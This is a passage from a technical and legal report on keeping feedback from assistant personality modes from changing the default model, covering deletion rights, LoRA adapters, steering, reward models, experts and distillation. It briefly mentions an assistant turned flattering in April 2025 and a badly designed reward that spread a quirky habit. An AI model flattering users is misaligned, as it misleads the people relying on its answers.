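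In reinforcement learning, earlier training steps also change which replies the model later writes and learns from. To remove her influence exactly, the company would have to return to a copy saved before it used her rating and repeat all later training without it. It could try training the model further to forget her details, but would then need to check that no prompt could still bring them out. Deletion would be much simpler if her rating had trained only a separate adapter. If the company has used the assistant's replies to train a successor, it may need to repair that model too.

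A company would need unusually good records to do any of this. For each rating, it would have to know which settings were on, what the user had been told, which training runs included the rating and which models came from those runs. The GDPR's general duty to document purposes and types of data does not clearly require records this detailed. Without them, though, the company could not honour withdrawals once training had begun.

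US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. That remedy suits a small model built on improperly used data. A regulator is unlikely to order a company to delete its main assistant because one user withdrew a thumbs-up, and such an order would be disproportionate.

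### People whose data the company never used

The companies can reply that users should expect their feedback to be used for training, since a feedback button exists to improve the product, and that they protect the people who provide it. One person's rating is hard to pick out among thousands. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Meta says that it may de-identify and aggregate certain data. Google can turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services whatever settings the user has chosen, so it evidently considers this use acceptable.

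This is a good answer to someone who fears that a thumbs-up will expose them, but it works less well for whole conversations, which can identify a person without an account name. The woman's instructions might mention her illness, her running club and her employer. The governments' proposal reflects part of this problem. It keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick explains that data with the names replaced would stop being personal only for a recipient who can't work out who the people are.

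De-identification also doesn't change how feedback affects the default model. A thousand ratings in favour of creature metaphors have the same effect on a reward model whether or not they are anonymous. The companies' reply therefore addresses the privacy of the people who gave feedback, but not whether their tastes should change the answers other people get.

Some outsiders have rights under data protection law because the data are about them. A user might describe a friend's illness to the assistant or share the friend's messages. In November 2025, Meta amended the page by Clark to clarify that it may train on private messages that someone in a chat chooses to share with its AI. The friend has rights over that information under the GDPR but may never find out that Meta has it.

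The student who gets a more whimsical answer about photosynthesis, by contrast, has no consent to withdraw and no record to delete, because no one used the student's data. The student could ask Google to correct a false statement that Gemini made about them, but not to remove a joke from the answer.

The student might not benefit even if a regulator found that the company had broken the law. The EDPB considers a model anonymous if there is only an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it, either directly or through questions. A model could fail that test if a prompt could reveal the woman's diabetes, but not for having a general fondness for jokes, which identifies nobody. If a company trains on data unlawfully and then makes the model anonymous, the EDPB says the earlier breach should not affect whether the company can lawfully operate the model. A company could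 therefore pay a fine for misusing Quirky users' ratings and keep offering the default model that those ratings had changed.

Default users would have to rely on other laws. Consumer protection law could help if the company had promised that personality modes would not affect the default, or if the change caused real harm, such as the flattery of April 2025. Making the default model slightly more whimsical would not break a promise, since none of the four companies has made one in its notices.

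## Training each mode in a separate adapter

A company could promise default users that personality modes will never change their replies. To keep that promise and still learn from mode feedback, it could train each mode in its own adapter, a set of added weights that loads only when the mode is on. Ratings from Quirky users would then make Quirky funnier without changing any weight that the default uses. Mode feedback could still affect the default through other things they share, such as training data and reward models.

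### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are tables of weights. The model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix, W0, and passes the result on. Ordinary training changes W0. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W0 alone and learning a correction to it:

W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Each row of A responds to one pattern in the input, and the matching column of B determines how the output changes. BA is the same size as W0, but it can only make changes that combine those 16 patterns.

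To train Quirky in this way, a company would:

1. Freeze W0, so that training can't change it.
2. Set B to zero and fill A with random numbers. BA is then zero, so Quirky starts out with the same weights as the default.
3. Run the model on Quirky conversations, with each matrix producing W0x + BAx, and adjust only A and B to make well-rated replies more likely.
4. Load A and B when a user selects Quirky, and leave them out for everyone else.

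W0 contains 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million. A and B together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. Every matrix the company adapts gets its own A and B.

The default never uses A or B, so training them can't change how it answers a given prompt. The penalty tested in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* only discourages such changes. The company can also easily check the result by confirming that every shared weight is identical before and after training.

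If OpenAI had trained Nerdy in a separate adapter, the reward that favoured creatures could not have directly increased goblin mentions in replies generated without that adapter.

### Whether a small adapter can learn enough

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which adapters learned as well as full training when the datasets were small or medium-sized. In reinforcement learning (RL) on maths problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full training. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information RL provides. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 replies to each produces 320,000 scores, each carrying roughly one bit of information, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million weights.

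A thumbs-up also carries about one bit of information, so even several hundred thousand ratings from a personality mode should fit in a small adapter. But adapters fell behind when the training data exceeded their capacity, and sometimes when the company processed many examples at once. The RL experiments rewarded correct answers and did not test whether people liked a reply's tone.

Adapters and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their test scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices. A company that switched to adapters would therefore need to test its personalities again.

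In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough manners. A larger model read each reply and described what to change to suit the intended manner. The adapter then learned to match the word probabilities that the original model produced when given this critique and a description of the manner. Replies that needed no revision did not count in the training.

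At test time, a small classifier chose the adapter or combination that suited each request. In 61.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, an AI judge preferred the result to a prompted persona chosen by the same classifier. The full method also beat adapters trained from the descriptions without critiques, with a win rate of 59.6%, so the feedback seems to have mattered. General ability barely changed. For example, the score on school maths problems went from 93.2% to 93.0%.

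These results are encouraging for keeping a personality in an adapter, but Shen and colleagues used a model's written critiques instead of users' ratings. A thumbs-up contains much less guidance about what to change. The advantage over a prompt was also moderate, so a company might reasonably decide that some modes don't need an adapter.

### Prompts, steering and reward models

Using only a system prompt keeps a mode completely separate, because the company doesn't train anything. Ratings don't change the mode unless staff read the feedback and rewrite the prompt. The model has to process a little extra text with every request, and the company can remove the mode by deleting that text.

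Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, had a model answer questions under pairs of opposing prompts, such as one that encouraged an outgoing character and one that suppressed it. They averaged the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, for each set of answers. Subtracting one average from the other gave a vector, v, for the trait. They then added it to the activations, h, as the model wrote new replies:

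h ← h + αv

Here α controls the strength. An AI judge rated the model's outgoingness at 45.4 out of 100 with α at 0, 85.0 with α at 1, and 97.7 with α at 2. On a personality test, steering scored 9.60 on average and fine-tuning scored 9.61.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes how to extract a vector automatically from a written definition of a trait, and includes experiments with humour, politeness and sycophancy. Making a vector from contrasting prompts doesn't involve users' ratings, but a company could use ratings to choose α, or train the vector itself on preferences. The default would remain unchanged as long as the company didn't add the vector to it.

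But steering can affect more than the intended trait. Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for nervousness and carelessness were similar. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found widespread side effects. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of those effects, so comparing vectors can't replace testing replies. A LessWrong post, *Persona vectors*, reports that steering a trained model away from unwanted traits worked but made it less intelligent.

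Steering can express a personality more strongly than prompting, but it may also do more damage to a model's other abilities. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that its best steering method, which adjusts every layer, expressed personality traits better than prompts did in all three models tested. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included the same method in a comparison covering up to 500 concepts and two models. No steering method in that comparison expressed the requested concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. For an optional tone setting, a slightly weaker personality is probably better than more side effects.

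A company can also use the feedback to train a personalised reward model, which scores replies according to the tastes of people using a particular mode. The assistant could write four replies for a Quirky user and show the one with the highest score. Its own weights would stay the same, but it would have to write four replies for each one it shows. This method can only choose among replies the assistant already writes. If 5% of them are funny, only 18.5% of groups of four (1 − 0.95⁴) contain a funny one. Training the shared assistant on labelled preferences, as in COMPO, avoids this limit, but keeping the modes separate then depends on the labels.

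### Experts whose data a company can withdraw

A module can also be much larger than an adapter. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several networks called experts, and a router chooses which ones process each piece of text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trained experts separately on different collections of documents, while freezing the original expert and the shared attention layers. Anyone running the finished model can withdraw a collection by removing its expert.

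When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but performed about as well on unrelated tasks. A version with four separately trained experts averaged 47.8 on a set of tests. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with twice as much.

They also tried to extract training documents. Given the opening words of 10,000 maths documents, the model with the maths expert reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that was not trained on the collection. A module for Quirky could therefore reveal one user's conversation to another Quirky user, though not through the default model.

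The experiment covered training on large amounts of text, which comes before a model learns to behave as an assistant. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing the shared layers worked badly in later training. An expert in using software tools scored 20.3 when the layers that read and produce tokens were frozen and 46.4 when they could change. In RL on maths, the reward hardly improved until the researchers unfroze shared layers. They therefore let each expert change its own copy of those layers and then averaged the copies.

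This weakens isolation. The averaged layers contain something from every expert, so deleting the Quirky expert would not remove its contribution to them. A low-rank adapter avoids the problem by adding separate corrections inside the shared layers without changing the layers themselves.

| Method | What it learns from mode feedback | Effect on the default's weights | Cost to serve | What needs testing | How to remove the mode |
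|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, unless staff rewrite it | None | Extra text in each request | Each prompt | Delete the prompt |
| Activation steering | Usually nothing; ratings can set the strength | None | A small calculation for each token | Each vector and strength | Delete the vector |
| Low-rank adapter | Style, and any facts in the feedback | None | A little memory and extra calculation | Each adapter, and any combinations | Delete A and B |
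| Personalised reward model | Which replies the mode's users like | None if it only chooses among finished replies | Several replies for each one shown | Each mode's choices | Delete its scores and the model |
| Separate expert | Style, knowledge and skills | None if the shared layers stay frozen | Much more memory and calculation | Each set of experts | Delete the expert |

Adapters need far less storage than copies of the whole model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 full versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 adapters would need 354 gigabytes. *LARA* (2026), which tests a related kind of small module, reports that seven behaviours and a 1.5-billion-parameter model fit in 3.12 gigabytes of memory, while seven full copies would have needed 21.6 gigabytes.

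A company can merge BA into W0 to answer faster, but merging makes it hard to process Quirky and Efficient requests together. Separate adapters avoid this problem, and Thinking Machines notes that current software can serve many of them at once. A mixture of experts takes more computation to run. With three experts active, FlexOlmo used 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model of comparable design.

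### How a mode can still reach the default

The most obvious way for a mode's habits to still reach the default model is through saved replies, which OpenAI thinks reinforced the goblin habit. A separate Nerdy adapter would not have prevented this if OpenAI had still trained the default on the adapter's replies, either through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or as preference data. A company should record which adapter, prompt and model version produced each reply, and train the default only on replies written with no mode switched on. When it uses one reply to generate or edit another, the new reply should keep the original's record.

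That rule has to cover whole conversations. Suppose a user asks three questions in Quirky and then returns to the default. The earlier jokes are still in the context, so the default may keep joking, and that reply would be labeled as default even though it reflects Quirky. The company should leave any conversation with an earlier reply from a mode out of the default's training data, or regenerate the default's reply without the mode's reply in the context.

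A shared reward model can also undo the separation, because its scores alone can pass Quirky users' liking for whimsy to the default. The default's reward model should learn only from ratings of default replies and from corrections the company has checked. Each mode can have its own reward model, but the company should not use that model to score, filter or select replies for the default.

Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, can pass on preferences even more directly. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) did this deliberately with personal adapters for language models on phones. In one task, the old model had learned how each of 19 people tagged films. The researchers ran it on stored film descriptions, recorded the probability it gave each tag, and trained an adapter on a newer model to match those probabilities. The new adapter preserved the old model's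 accuracy and came within 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by retraining on the person's own tags.

Much of the personalisation also carried over when the film descriptions had nothing to do with the user. So a company that distilled its Quirky assistant into the next default could transfer Quirky users' tastes even if all the questions came from default users. To prevent this, the company should distil from a model with every adapter off and the default system prompt on. It should also start the next model from the original W0, because a copy with BA merged into it would contain the mode from the start.

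Another difficulty is that an adapter trained for one base model may not fit the next. When Chen and colleagues moved personal adapters to a retrained model with the same structure, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the answers that had been correct became wrong. Some upgrades also change the number of layers or the vocabulary, so the adapter won't load. Steering vectors may last longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) suggests that a vector remains usable after further fine-tuning of the same model, but fine-tuning changes a model less than replacing it does.

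A company that often updates its assistant would have to retrain its adapters often. To save work, it might train the personalities into the shared weights, which would end the isolation. It would be better to retrain each adapter from feedback the company still has permission to use, and to offer the mode through a prompt until the new adapter passes its tests. Distilling an old adapter into a new one avoids keeping the ratings, but it also preserves the effect of ratings that users have since withdrawn, so the company would first need to respect any deletion rights that apply.

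### Small modes, extra tests and custom instructions

A new mode may not receive enough feedback to train an adapter. If it produces 100,000 replies and users rate 0.6% of them, the company gets 600 ratings. In the film-tagging experiment, about 70 to 190 labelled films per person were enough to personalise a model, but choosing one of 15 tags is much easier than learning a character for open conversation. Shen and colleagues used 6,400 requests to train their four manners.

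Chen and colleagues started personal adapters from one that had already learned the task from public data. A company could similarly train one general adapter for playful replies and start Quirky and other small playful modes from it. Tastes would pass between those modes but not to the default. The company could also add its own critiques or rewards. A badly designed reward would still harm the mode, as the Nerdy reward did, but the harm would be easier to contain.

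The extra testing is a more serious drawback. Tests on the default would not show whether Friendly had become more flattering, so the company would need to check each mode for factual errors, flattery and dangerous advice, and repeat the checks whenever it retrained that mode's adapter or replaced the base model.

Letting users combine modes greatly increases the amount of testing needed. ChatGPT has seven styles and four additional controls, so if each control has three levels, there are 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. Testing each adapter separately would not show how they behave together. When Shen and colleagues combined their warm and thorough adapters, the AI judge preferred the mixture to the warm adapter alone in 81% of comparisons, but to the thorough adapter alone in only 47%. A company could reduce the number of adapter combinations by using adapters only for the main personalities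 and prompts for the smaller controls. It would still need to do some testing, because prompts can change behaviour too.

Custom instructions vary too much for the same approach. One adapter in the phone study took up 35 megabytes, even though its base model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Storing one for each of 100 million users would require 3.5 petabytes. More importantly, most people would provide almost no training data. Someone who received 1,000 replies and rated 0.6% of them would leave six ratings.

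*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares several alternatives, including a shared adapter that learns to use information about each user that is placed before the request, and a hypernetwork, which is a separate network that generates an adapter for each user. Either could serve people with custom instructions without changing the default model, but one person's feedback could still affect other people who write instructions. Memory has the same problem on a larger scale, because if most users had it switched on, an adapter for all of them would amount to a second default.

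### Sharing corrections but keeping style separate

The strongest objection to complete isolation is that it would also keep Quirky users' factual corrections, and any gains in honesty, from reaching default users.

The company could instead train the shared model on facts and the adapters on style. Staff or an automated filter would separate corrections from matters of taste, check the corrections against reliable sources, and give the default model only the verified facts. The default model would then write the new training answer without seeing the user's message or the original Quirky reply. The company would train the shared model on these answers before training the adapters, because changing the shared model later would mean retraining them.

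Two small studies use parts of this design. *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026) uses one adapter for the substance of a mental coach's answers and separate adapters for fictional characters, each trained on 20 examples. It aims to test the separation, not to build a good coach. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes personal adapters that rewrite AI-edited text in a user's own style. A chat assistant could write a default answer first and then have the Quirky adapter rewrite it. That would take longer and could introduce new errors, but the company could compare the two versions to check whether the facts had changed.

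The split depends on sorting the feedback correctly. In the earlier example, 20% of a mode's feedback is corrections that apply to everyone, the rest is taste, and the filter is right 86% of the time. From 10,000 pieces of feedback, the filter would pass 1,720 corrections and 1,120 tastes to the shared model. Suppose a fact check then accepts 90% of those corrections and 5% of those tastes. If its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, 1,548 corrections and 56 tastes would remain. Tastes would make up only 3.5% of the shared material, but 452 of the 2,000 useful corrections, or 23%, would be lost.

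Losing a correction is usually easier to repair than letting a taste change the shared weights. The company can add the correction if a default user later reports the same error, but it may have to retrain the model to remove the effects of a taste. That favours a strict filter for common subjects. On specialised subjects, where one Quirky user may be the only person to notice an error, the company should have someone review rejected corrections.

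The filter's mistakes matter for their pattern as well as their number. Some of the 56 tastes will cancel out if they vary widely, but they will all encourage the same habit if the filter repeatedly accepts praise for animal metaphors as evidence of a clearer explanation. The company should therefore group the accepted feedback by subject and wording, and inspect any unusually common preference.

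It is sometimes unclear whether feedback should train a mode's adapter or the default model. For example, a user in Cynical mode might complain that the assistant praised a weak business plan. The company could treat the complaint as a sign of a possible weakness in the default model and let default users choose between the original answer and a franker one.
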